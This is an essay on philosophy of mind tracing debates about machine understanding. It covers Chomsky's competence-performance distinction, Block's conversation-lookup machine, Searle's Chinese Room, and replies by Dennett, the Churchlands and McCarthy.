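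Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why artificial intelligence should fail. This is fair, but it does not prove that artificial intelligence can succeed. Large language models are programs that already converse on almost any subject, so programs can evidently handle much of ordinary conversation. A proof about all conversations would need a definition of a "fitting" reply as exact as the definition of a program that stops, and nobody has one. For example, it is unclear what reply would fit a remark that takes a thousand years to read.

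### Competence and performance

Linguists face a similar problem with sentences. It may seem odd to say that speakers know an infinite language when no one could say or follow a sentence of a million words. Chomsky dealt with this by distinguishing *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the actual use of it. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. Natural speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but nobody concludes that these are part of English grammar.

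Chomsky drew a matching distinction between grammatical sentences, which the rules allow, and acceptable ones, which people find natural and can easily understand. The subject of one of his examples is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Each relative clause is formed in the normal way, and most readers can work the phrase out with a little effort, but hardly anybody would say it. Chomsky attributed this to the limits of memory. The phrase nests one clause in the middle of another, so the reader has to hold two unfinished clauses in mind. Sentences like "Ann thinks that Bob says that it is raining" add each new clause at the end, so the reader never has to return to an earlier one. A device with a fixed memory can follow such sentences to any length, as the six-state device does.

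Miller and Chomsky explained the distinction by comparing two hypothetical devices that do arithmetic. The first contains the general rules of arithmetic but has too little workspace for long calculations. The second is built to do only the calculations that the first can manage. The two behave identically until they are given more memory. The first can then do longer calculations without new instructions, while engineers would have to redesign the second. A person who can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their head resembles the first device. Miller and Chomsky concluded that only a model of that kind could explain why people improve when they get memory aids.

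This gives the idea of unlimited competence some empirical content. It is a claim about what would happen if memory were less of a constraint, and one can partly test it by giving people pencil and paper. The test can cover only finite cases, and paper helps less with conversation than with multiplication. Chomsky also insisted that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or hearer. The grammar specifies which structures sentences have, but not the steps by which anyone produces or understands them, so two systems could share a grammar and work quite differently inside.

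The same distinction applies to the room. The person inside, like every Chinese speaker, will die after finitely many replies, but that limit on performance doesn't determine what the rulebook covers.

### Why the impossibility argument fails

A finite rulebook can cover an unbounded language, contrary to the general form of the impossibility argument, which holds that a rulebook that ends cannot cover a language that does not. The grammar above has seven rules and produces sentences without limit. Finite rules also work for languages that need more memory. Two rules are enough to generate the language of matching a's and b's, which no finite-state device can generate.

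The argument would also imply that Chinese speakers cannot handle their own language, because their brains are finite too. A defender could reply that speakers do not work by following rules. That may be so, but then the obstacle is the use of rules, and the lengths of the book and the language are irrelevant.

The claim is true of a finite lookup table, but Searle allows the room to run any program, so the claim is an objection only to a room that works by lookup.

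The room would also be impossible if fitting replies were uncomputable, and the argument could be rebuilt on that basis. This would require a proof about conversation comparable to the proof about halting. The counting argument is not such a proof, because it shows only that a set picked at random from all sets of strings would almost certainly have no finite description, and Chinese conversation is not a randomly picked set. French's argument from bodily experience at least has the right form, because it concerns something particular to conversation. It would still have to show that no program could capture the effects of that experience, and the unlimited length of sentences doesn't help to show this.

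## The machine that stores every conversation, 1956 to 1981

No finite table can cover an unbounded language, but one could in principle supply a suitable reply at every point in every conversation of up to an hour. In 1956, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy briefly suggested such a machine as a difficulty for Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. The machine could pass just by looking up its replies. They concluded that a definition of thinking must take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", as McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

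The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned this suggestion into a detailed argument.

### The claim Block attacks

Block argues against a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. Applied to the Turing test, this view implies that anything that passes is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason at all rather than cleverer than average.

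Block begins by strengthening the behaviourist view he wants to refute. Human judges are unreliable, because simple programs can fool them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. At a contest in Boston in 1991, five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human, as Block recalls in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. He therefore removes the judge from the test and asks only whether the replies are "sensible", meaning reasonable contributions to the conversation so far. He doubts that anyone can define this without mentioning minds, but lets the behaviourist assume that it can be done.

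He also replaces actual behaviour with the capacity for it. A paralysed person says nothing, and a clever person may pretend to be stupid, but both still have the capacity to reply sensibly. On the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

The machine is meant to refute one half of this view, that the capacity is *sufficient* for intelligence. The usual objections to behaviourism do not apply to that half. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block tries to describe a machine that could. If he succeeds, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

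Block leaves open the possibility that machines can think. He expects that an intelligent machine would have general methods for learning and solving problems, and he says that its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. He also allows that hypothetical Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

### How the machine works

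Block calls a string of sentences *typable* if a person could type it in an hour or less. There are finitely many typable strings because a keyboard has finitely many keys and typing speed is limited. He then keeps only the *sensible* strings, which are conversations in which at least one party talks sense. That party's replies have to suit the occasion, so nonsense is a sensible reply if the other person says "Let's see you talk nonsense".

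A large team of programmers, with plenty of time and money, records all the sensible strings on tape. Suppose that the two parties take turns to type one sentence each and that the interrogator begins. The machine then works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
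4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.
5. The process continues in the same way until the hour is up.

The search never fails, because the tape contains a sensible continuation for everything the interrogator could type in the time left. The programmers do not have to guess which topics will come up, because they write a reply to every possible input. In an online discussion, under the name NedBlock (2010), Block explained that these inputs include a description of a laser and descriptions of similar devices that would violate the laws of physics.

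Another version of the machine stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. They can keep the replies consistent by imagining a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew sat her at a teletype to answer silly questions. In Block's later account she is called Aunt Bubbles, and when asked to explain general relativity, she says that her nephew is the professor.

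If the interrogator makes three remarks and chooses each from a list of ten, the programmers must write 10 replies to opening remarks, 100 to sequences of two remarks and 1,000 to sequences of three, or 1,110 in total. A fourth remark would require 10,000 more. Each reply is written for a whole sequence of remarks, so the machine can correctly answer "What did I ask you first?" without working out what the question refers to.

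The table must also specify when to type each character because, as McDermott points out, Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He adds that the judges must not compare notes, because they would soon become suspicious of a machine that gave each of them the same answers to the same questions.

### Why Block thinks it is unintelligent

Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent itself. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator arrived, so the capacity to reply now belongs to the machine.

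He also describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. He plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his intelligence, because he is only passing on other people's moves.

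Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", although these comparisons suggest that the reason is its second-hand replies. In a footnote he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks intelligence requires richer processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is. He argues that he does not need to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition.

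This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how sure we are about the example. Nobody doubts that paper clips are lifeless, but Block's machine is far stranger, and some philosophers and computer scientists are less sure than he is that it lacks intelligence.

### A machine too large to exist

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them also make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

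The tree needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each sequence of remarks. If 50 of the 100 sentences are the interrogator's, there are about 10<sup>750</sup> complete paths through the tree. This estimate leaves out the nonsense and spelling mistakes that interrogators can also type. McDermott allows for more varied remarks and gets a tree with more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> branching points. Physics may impose a much stricter limit. The computational linguist Stuart Shieber later calculated that a machine of this kind could last only a few seconds in a Turing test, as he reports in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015).

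Block replies that the machine only has to be *logically* possible, meaning its description contains no contradiction, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, even a universe with different laws of physics has no married bachelors. Similarly, if intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, no universe can contain an unintelligent machine with that capacity. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of our own universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside something the size of a human head.

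This argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as this capacity, but not against the more modest claim that, in the actual world, passing a long Turing test is excellent evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle and defends a claim of the modest kind. Turing may have needed nothing stronger. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing was not offering a definition and needed only a test that works in the real world.

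### A test without a time limit

Since the programmers have to know how long the test will last, an opponent might suggest choosing its length at random. Block grants that the machine can only pass tests up to some maximum length, but replies that the same is true of people. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. If intelligence required passing tests of any length, no human would be intelligent.

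Even if medicine one day abolished death from old age, everyone would eventually die in an accident. Block therefore suggests storing enough conversation in the machine to last the median human lifespan, the age by which half of all people have died. The machine would then do as well as the median person.

Choosing the test's length at random would help less than the opponent hopes. Suppose the examiner tosses a coin after each hour and stops at the first tails. A machine with twenty hours of stored conversation would run out only if the first twenty tosses were all heads, which happens about once in a million tests.

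### Unlimited capacity

The next objection Block considers relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Without boredom, limited memory and death, a person could understand sentences of any length and presumably pass a Turing test of any length. The string-searching machine could not, however much one idealizes, because it cannot produce a reply after the last sentence on its tapes.

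Block "cheerfully" concedes that people probably do have an infinite capacity, in the idealized sense, that his machine lacks. But he argues that a behaviourist cannot use this difference. To state it, the behaviourist would have to say, roughly, that a system is intelligent if its language-processing mechanisms would go on replying sensibly for ever, provided that they had unlimited memory, that the system wanted to reply sensibly, and that its emotions did not interrupt. This definition distinguishes language processing from memory, motivation and emotion, and assumes that they really are separate in human beings. If memory and language processing turned out to be inseparable, it might make no sense to imagine increasing memory while leaving language processing alone.

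A behaviourist could reply that having enough memory may be just another condition inside the system. Block already lets capacities depend on such conditions, such as whether a machine's fuses are intact, as long as the behaviourist describes them in physical or functional terms. Miller and Chomsky's device has general rules of arithmetic, and an engineer could distinguish it from its limited imitation without any theory of the mind, by giving each some blank storage and watching what it did next.

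But the engineer has to add *blank* storage. If the extra tape already contained another hour of sensible strings, Block's machine would keep talking too. Whether storage is blank or full of answers depends on how a device uses it, so the engineer needs to know something about how the device works. Block's reply therefore succeeds. Anyone who calls only the person intelligent, because only the person could go on with more memory, is appealing to inner organization, which is what Block set out to defend. Shieber suggests that even talk of capacities may go beyond pure behaviourism, since a sample of someone's replies cannot show what they would have said to different remarks.

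The concession still matters because it means the machine differs from a person in what it could do as well as in how it does it. Given more memory, a person could continue the conversation, but the machine would also need new entries in its table. Block's example therefore shows at most that a *bounded* capacity for conversation is not enough for intelligence. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having general procedures can accept the whole argument, because the machine has no general procedure for conversation.

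Block seems content with this. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* he calls the difference between people and the machine "very important" and says the core of our understanding of the mind lies with competence, not performance. He presents the belief that people could go on for ever as the conventional wisdom of cognitive science and does not try to prove it.

### Loops and endless tapes

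The opponent tries again, this time without mentioning mental mechanisms. If people died only in accidents, there would be no upper limit on how long an individual person could continue, but every individual machine would still have one.

Block answers that a long life is not enough to keep a conversation going for ever, because conversation also depends on how memory works. If people cannot erase anything from long-term memory, it will eventually fill up and they will no longer be able to converse normally. Beings whose full memories made them senile after two hundred years could still have been intelligent before then, so intelligence cannot require the ability to converse for ever. If the behaviourist adds that the system must be able to erase memories, the definition once again refers to mental mechanisms.

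Even people who can erase memories have only a finite amount of memory. If their memory holds at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might join the ends of the strings to their beginnings after, say, a thousand years. The resulting "loop-searcher" could talk for ever. A being with a much better memory would find its conversation unbearably repetitive, but Block thinks such a being would find human conversation repetitive too.

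Block gives the loop-searcher an unlimited range by making it a different kind of machine from the original lookup table. Suppose that a speaker's memory holds *m* binary digits and that each reply depends only on the contents of that memory and the latest remark. The memory can be in at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. If remarks have a maximum length, a finite table can list a reply and a next state for every combination of state and remark. This table covers conversations of every length because many different conversations lead to the same entry. It is a finite-state device, and it counts as a procedure, although an extremely large one, because it applies one fixed set of instructions repeatedly.

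The loop-searcher also cannot match the idealized person from the previous objection, who has unlimited memory. If an interrogator typed the letter *a* for years and then asked how many they had typed, a person with enough paper could have kept count. A device with a fixed number of states would eventually give the same answer for two different counts, for the same reason that no such device can check whether a string has equal numbers of a's and b's.

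Block's last suggestion is that the programmers could keep adding to the strings during the conversation, writing on tape that the machine has already used. This version does not depend on human forgetfulness. He even imagines ever smaller creatures inside the machine lengthening the tapes without limit. The programmers never see the interrogator's remarks, so he holds that the machine itself still produces the replies. Since the tapes could in principle grow by chance, with no programmers, he concludes that even a capacity to converse forever is not logically sufficient for intelligence.

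This is hard to fault as a point about logical possibility, provided one agrees that a table searcher is unintelligent. But Block acknowledges that this machine has no fixed program. It has an endless supply of new entries, so it is not a finite rulebook that covers an unbounded language. The version with programmers has a further problem, because the tapes grow enormously unless the programmers can abandon branches that the conversation has passed by, as Block says in a footnote. To identify those branches, the programmers need information about what the interrogator has said, and the machine then begins to resemble the two-way radio.

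### Is the table so different from a program?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another objection when Block presented an earlier version of the paper in 1978. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies, so long as the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs. This rules out the table, but Block replies that it also gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that people may be no better at avoiding the explosion, and that our own methods may only postpone it long enough to be useful.

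Block also doubts that ruling out tables would be enough. He imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it could simulate a year with the same equipment as an hour. Block suggests that this machine, too, is unintelligent, even though it follows a general procedure. He only sketches his argument, which he extends to machines that simulate a person's psychology, and Shieber reports that Block later thought the claim went too far. The string-searching machine doesn't support the claim, since Block blames that machine's stupidity on its simple processing.

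McDermott challenges the contrast between tables and programs by starting with a program and turning it into a table. Suppose that a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. If it will run for only an hour, a programmer can "unroll" it. An instruction to repeat a step three times becomes three copies of the step, and a choice that depends on the interrogator's remark becomes a separate branch for each possible remark. Enough of these changes turn the program into a table like Block's without altering its replies. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, so he concludes that the table would be as intelligent as the original program but with a shorter life.

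This shows that a table of conversations need not come from programmers who thought up each reply. But small changes can add up to a large one even if nobody can say where the important difference arises, just as removing hairs one at a time eventually makes a man bald. Each change preserves the replies, but this guarantees that it preserves intelligence only if intelligence depends on the replies alone, which Block denies. The unrolled table also can't continue for another hour without new entries, whereas the original program would need only the extra time and more blank storage.

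### Whether the fault lies in the behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but rejects Block's explanation. He argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

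A behaviourist who denies that Block's machine is intelligent has to find a difference between its behaviour and a person's. During the hour-long conversation there doesn't have to be one, since Block can have the programmers store whatever a person would have said. The clearest difference comes afterwards, when the person can answer another question and the machine cannot. A behaviourist can fairly point to this difference, because an observer would see it. But people also fall silent when they are exhausted or die, and we do not conclude that they were never intelligent. To treat the machine's silence differently, we have to know that it stopped because it had run out of stored replies, which is a fact about its inner workings.

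## Searle's room and the objection from unlimited language, 1980 to 1990

Block thought that a machine's intelligence depends partly on how it works, and he allowed that a program that worked in the right way might be intelligent. In 1980 Searle argued more broadly that no program is enough for understanding, however it works. Whether a machine looks up its replies or computes them therefore matters much less to Searle's argument than to Block's.

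### What the room contains

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies it as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. In one of Searle's stories, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story doesn't include this. If he is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, most people would say yes. The program could answer such questions because it contained a "script", a representation of what people know about restaurants.

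Searle's room has the same components. The person inside receives three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English, and does not know what the people outside call any of these materials.

| In the room | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese symbols | The script |
| Second batch | The story |
| Third batch | The questions |
| Rules in English | The program |
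| Symbols the person hands back | The answers |

Some rules connect the story with the script. Others connect the questions with the story and the script, and specify which symbols to hand back. The rules are "formal", which means only that the person can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes.

The person also receives stories and questions in English and answers them in the ordinary way. Searle supposes that the programmers have become so good at writing rules, and the person so good at following them, that the Chinese answers are as convincing as the English ones. Schank's program could do far less. The philosopher David Cole points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it could answer only a few questions about events in a restaurant.

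### Whether the rulebook is a table

Popular retellings often turn the rulebook into a list of answers. In Logos Con Carne's *The Giant File Room* (2019), a clerk matches the symbols on each request to a record in a huge file room. Even the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers at one point to Searle's "pad of paper and lookup table".

Some of Searle's wording encourages this. He describes the person as writing "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle". A later version for *Scientific American*, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), describes a rule book for "matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols".

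But nothing in the 1980 paper requires a table. A list that paired each question with one answer would fail, because "Did the man eat the hamburger?" needs a different answer after each of the two stories. A table could instead have an entry for each combination of story and question, but 1,000 stories with 50 questions each would need 50,000 entries, and every new story would add 50 more. A script avoids this because the same information about restaurants can be used for many stories.

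The person also has equipment that a table would not need. When Searle presents an objection to his argument, he describes a ledger of rules, "data banks" of Chinese symbols, and plenty of scratch paper for calculations, and he accepts this description in his answer. He also says his argument applies to any Turing machine simulation of the mind. In 1990 he gave an example of the kind of rule he meant: print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The six-line machine for adding 1 consists of rules like this.

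Searle's room could run a lookup table, because searching a list is a formal process. His argument therefore applies both to Block's machine and to programs that Block thought might be intelligent.

### The argument in steps

Searle calls his target *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He has no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his main argument roughly as follows:

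1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" means that the understanding must come from running the program, so it would not count if the person in the room learned Chinese from evening lessons. The first premise also covers *any* system that runs the program, so one system that runs it without understanding is enough to refute strong AI.

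Searle later stated the argument in more general terms. In the version of Searle from 1990, "syntax" refers to the form of symbols and "semantics" to their meaning:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

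Critics mostly attack the third premise, which the Chinese Room is meant to support. Searle says the premise is true by definition at one level, because form and meaning are different things. But two different properties can still always occur together. Having equal sides is different from having equal angles, yet every triangle with equal sides has equal angles. So even if form and meaning differ by definition, every system running a certain program might also grasp meanings. Searle therefore needs the room, or some other argument, to show that a system could run the program without grasping meanings.

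Searle denies that running a program is what makes human beings understand, but he does not conclude that machines cannot think. He says that human beings are machines and that their brains can be described as running programs.

### Why Searle can accept the procedure argument

Searle's 1980 paper does not discuss the fact that language is unlimited. It comes closest when he remarks that people can express one belief in an indefinite number of ways in different languages. He uses this to show that beliefs are defined by their content, not their form. His answer to the generativity objection therefore has to be reconstructed from what he wrote about programs in general.

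The procedure argument is right that a finite rulebook covering an unbounded language must contain general procedures. The room Searle describes does not have to cover every possible question, because its answers only have to be as good as a native speaker's. But Searle allows "any formal program you like", so a critic can choose one with unlimited coverage.

Searle can accept all this because a general procedure is just as formal as a table. He argues that a person could follow the computer's formal principles, whatever they are, without understanding anything. He explicitly says he is not making the point that two machines can give the same answers while working on different formal principles.

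Searle's opponents also accepted that a finite program can have unlimited range. In their 1990 reply to him in Scientific American, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed relation between inputs and outputs. They disagreed with Searle about what follows when a machine does so.

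The machine that adds 1 shows why unlimited range does not help the person in the room understand the symbols. Suppose its six lines of instructions use a squiggle instead of 0 and a squoggle instead of 1. Someone who receives "squoggle squiggle squoggle squoggle" (eleven) follows the instructions and returns "squoggle squoggle squiggle squiggle" (twelve). They can do this for numbers of any length without knowing that the marks are numerals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing described something similar in 1948, a chess program written in ordinary English that a person could carry out without knowing how to play chess.

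An observant person might eventually notice that the squiggles and squoggles behave like numbers. But that person would learn this by thinking about the procedure, and could follow it just as well without noticing.

The procedure argument also shows very little about the procedures. ELIZA, one of the programs Searle mentions, is a finite program that can search a remark of any length for key words and produce a reply, but few people would say that it understands the remarks. Its defect is that many of its replies are not sensible. Searle's room is more impressive than a program that gives an unlimited number of bad answers because its answers fit the questions so well.

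The argument does remove a poor reason for agreeing with Searle, however. Readers who picture a giant phrasebook may deny that the room understands because it only looks things up, which is also why Block denied that his machine was intelligent. This reason does not apply to a program that keeps track of a story, combines it with general knowledge and works out what probably happened. Searle needs readers to deny that such a program understands, too.

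Unlimited language also counts against one of Searle's secondary claims, that there is "not the slightest reason" to suppose that formal programs contribute to human understanding. People with finite brains can understand an unlimited range of new sentences, which is some reason to think that they use a finite set of general rules. This is not conclusive, because the brain's general methods might not be formal programs, and Chomsky did not offer his grammars as models of how people produce or understand sentences. Searle's main conclusion is that formal programs are not enough for understanding, and this argument does not refute it, because people could need such rules to understand English and still need something else.

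### What the whole system understands

A critic who wants to show that the room understands Chinese first has to say who or what understands it. The person inside doesn't know a word of Chinese. According to the *systems reply*, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

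Searle answers that the person could memorize the rules and the stored symbols, do the calculations in their head, and leave the room. The person would then contain the entire system but still would not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either.

This does not follow automatically, because a part of someone can do things that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, according to Jack Copeland, when we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains solve equations that most of us could not. If so, a system that understands Chinese might exist inside someone who does not understand it.

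Searle considers the suggestion that the person would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that a story is about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. Defenders of the systems reply would reject this description of the Chinese subsystem, since they hold that the system knows about hamburgers even though the person knows only about squiggles.

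Cole illustrates the difference with more personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will express memories and opinions that come from the program, not describe Searle's height or breakfast. Cole concludes that if running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is someone other than Searle. This explains how there could be understanding in the room even though Searle doesn't know Chinese, but it doesn't show that there is any.

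Searle also objects that the only support for the systems reply is that the system gives the right answers by running a program, and whether that is enough for understanding is the question in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information and running programs, so the reply may imply that stomachs have minds. A defender can answer that a stomach does not run a program for conversing in Chinese, but must still explain why running that particular program produces a mind.

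The systems reply does not depend on unlimited language. It would be the same if the room accepted only questions of up to ten words. Unlimited language does affect Searle's answer, partly in his favour. Nobody could memorize a table like Block's, but a finite book of general procedures might be short enough to learn by heart, so the procedure argument makes Searle's story easier to imagine.

The calculations are a greater problem, because there is no limit to how much scratch paper a long conversation could require. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, Searle asked readers to imagine that the person has "a super memory and a super intelligence". Linguists also set aside the limits of memory when they say that speakers know an infinite language, so a critic who relies on that idealization has little reason to object when Searle does the same.

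### Dennett and the size of the program

Searle mocked the idea that a person who knows no Chinese could understand it in combination with some "bits of paper". Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted his paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*. In their critical commentary, they misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper". Searle accused them of fabricating the quotation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett apologized for the error but argued that Searle's actual phrase was misleading too.

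Dennett suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He argued that a program able to pass every Turing test would be "many orders of magnitude grander than anything yet written", and that such a large system might well have powers that none of its parts has. He did not mean that the library would give the person new powers. He pointed out that people enjoy pizza, but that it would be a mistake to look for the part of a person that enjoys it.

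Searle replied that he had always imagined a very large number of bits of paper, and he agreed that a system can have properties its parts lack. But he objected that even a system as big as the Library of Congress has no way to attach meaning to its symbols, and that nobody had begun to show how it could.

Their published disagreement is about size and complexity, not unboundedness. The seven-rule grammar fits on a small card but produces infinitely many sentences, while Block's table would be larger than the observable universe but cover only an hour of conversation. Even if a room accepted only questions of up to twenty words, its program would have to be rich, because people could still ask about restaurants, breakfast, politics, jokes and much else.

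In *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, a survey of the debate written soon after Searle's 1990 article, Bourbaki reports that Searle's critics made a version of Dennett's point. They held that any rules good enough to pass the Turing test would be so complex that the system's structure and behaviour would rival a brain's. Someone watching one neuron at a time might see no sign of thought either, just as nobody can see that water is wet by examining one molecule. The critics also noted that a person working through the rules by hand would probably die before finishing the first answer.

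These are good reasons to distrust a quick judgement about the room. If we cannot really imagine the system, our feeling that it doesn't understand is weak evidence. But the feeling's unreliability is not evidence that the system does understand.

The Churchlands argued that a sufficiently large network of simple units might have mental features that no single unit has. In reply, Searle imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit. He granted that mental features might emerge from the size and complexity of such a system, but said this would have nothing to do with computation. One person working step by step can carry out any computation many people carry out at once, so if the computation does not give that person understanding, it does not give the gym understanding either.

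The two ways of working compute the same results but may take very different amounts of time. Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that this difference matters. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both would give the same answers to the same inputs, but only the fast machine could steer a body through a changing world. Dennett thought we might therefore call the fast one a mind and not the slow one. Unlimited range cannot explain that difference, since both machines cover the same inputs.

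Dennett also rejected Searle's premise about syntax. He said that a program on a shelf does nothing, but that the right program running on a fast enough machine has *derived intentionality*. Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is derived when it comes from something else, as a road sign's meaning comes from the people who use it. Searle held that human thoughts have meaning of their own, which he called intrinsic intentionality. Dennett denied that anything has it, including people.

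If Dennett is right about human thought, Searle's contrast between minds and programs loses its basis. But the complexity of the room's program doesn't establish such a large claim about the mind. Searle answered the chapter in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that Dennett assumed what the Chinese Room was meant to challenge, that anything that behaves as if it had mental states must have them.

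### McCarthy and the meaning of long texts

John McCarthy, who had suggested the conversation table with Shannon in 1956, took up a different part of Searle's argument. In a 1990 article, Searle imagined that the person in the room gets bored and decides to interpret the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking through the window might interpret them as stock-market predictions. Searle said the number of such interpretations has no limit, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

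McCarthy (1989) replied in a draft, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, that this is false for texts of any substantial length. If someone reads a Chinese sentence about a dog as a prediction about IBM, the character for "dog" must then mean "IBM" wherever it appears, and the other characters in the sentence must keep their new meanings too. After a few more sentences, the new interpretation stops making sense.

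Codebreakers rely on the same effect. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. McCarthy says that an English message in such a cipher generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters, a length called the *unicity distance*.

A short calculation gives a figure of this size. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to rearrange the alphabet, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Picking out one of them takes about 88 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.7 bits. McCarthy puts the figure for written English at about one bit per letter, because English is predictable. Each letter of the message therefore provides about 3.7 bits of evidence against wrong solutions, so picking out the right one takes about 88 ÷ 3.7,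 or 24, letters. McCarthy expected the distance for Chinese to be longer, but not more than a few hundred characters.

He challenged Searle to take one page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which it is a stock-market prediction. He admitted that one can always invent such a language, but its description would almost certainly be as long as the conversation and would grow with it. The invented language works like a lookup table that assigns meanings one by one, while an ordinary Chinese dictionary and grammar stay the same length.

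Length therefore matters in McCarthy's argument, but a page is enough. An unlimited conversation would strengthen his point slightly, since no finite table could assign a special meaning to every sentence in it.

However, length does not always settle an interpretation. Suppose an electronic component's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the component computes "and". If low voltage means "true", it computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Both interpretations are equally short and remain consistent however long the component runs. McCarthy's argument depends on the rich patterns of natural language, and it is much stronger against the chess and stock-market interpretations than against all possible reinterpretations.

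A defender of Searle could also grant that the text has only one reasonable interpretation and still deny that the system understands it. A Chinese novel has essentially one sensible interpretation, but it does not understand Chinese. This reply is a reconstruction, but it follows Searle's distinction between what symbols mean to outsiders and what they mean to the system.

McCarthy had a further argument that this reply does not answer. He imagined a scientist who examines the running program's memory as well as its output, interprets some structures in the memory as beliefs about the world and others as goals, and finds that the system generally does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thought a very different interpretation was unlikely to explain the behaviour equally well, about as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. A novel has no changing internal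 states to interpret in this way. He said he could not yet make this a practical challenge because no AI system of the time could carry on a sensible general conversation.

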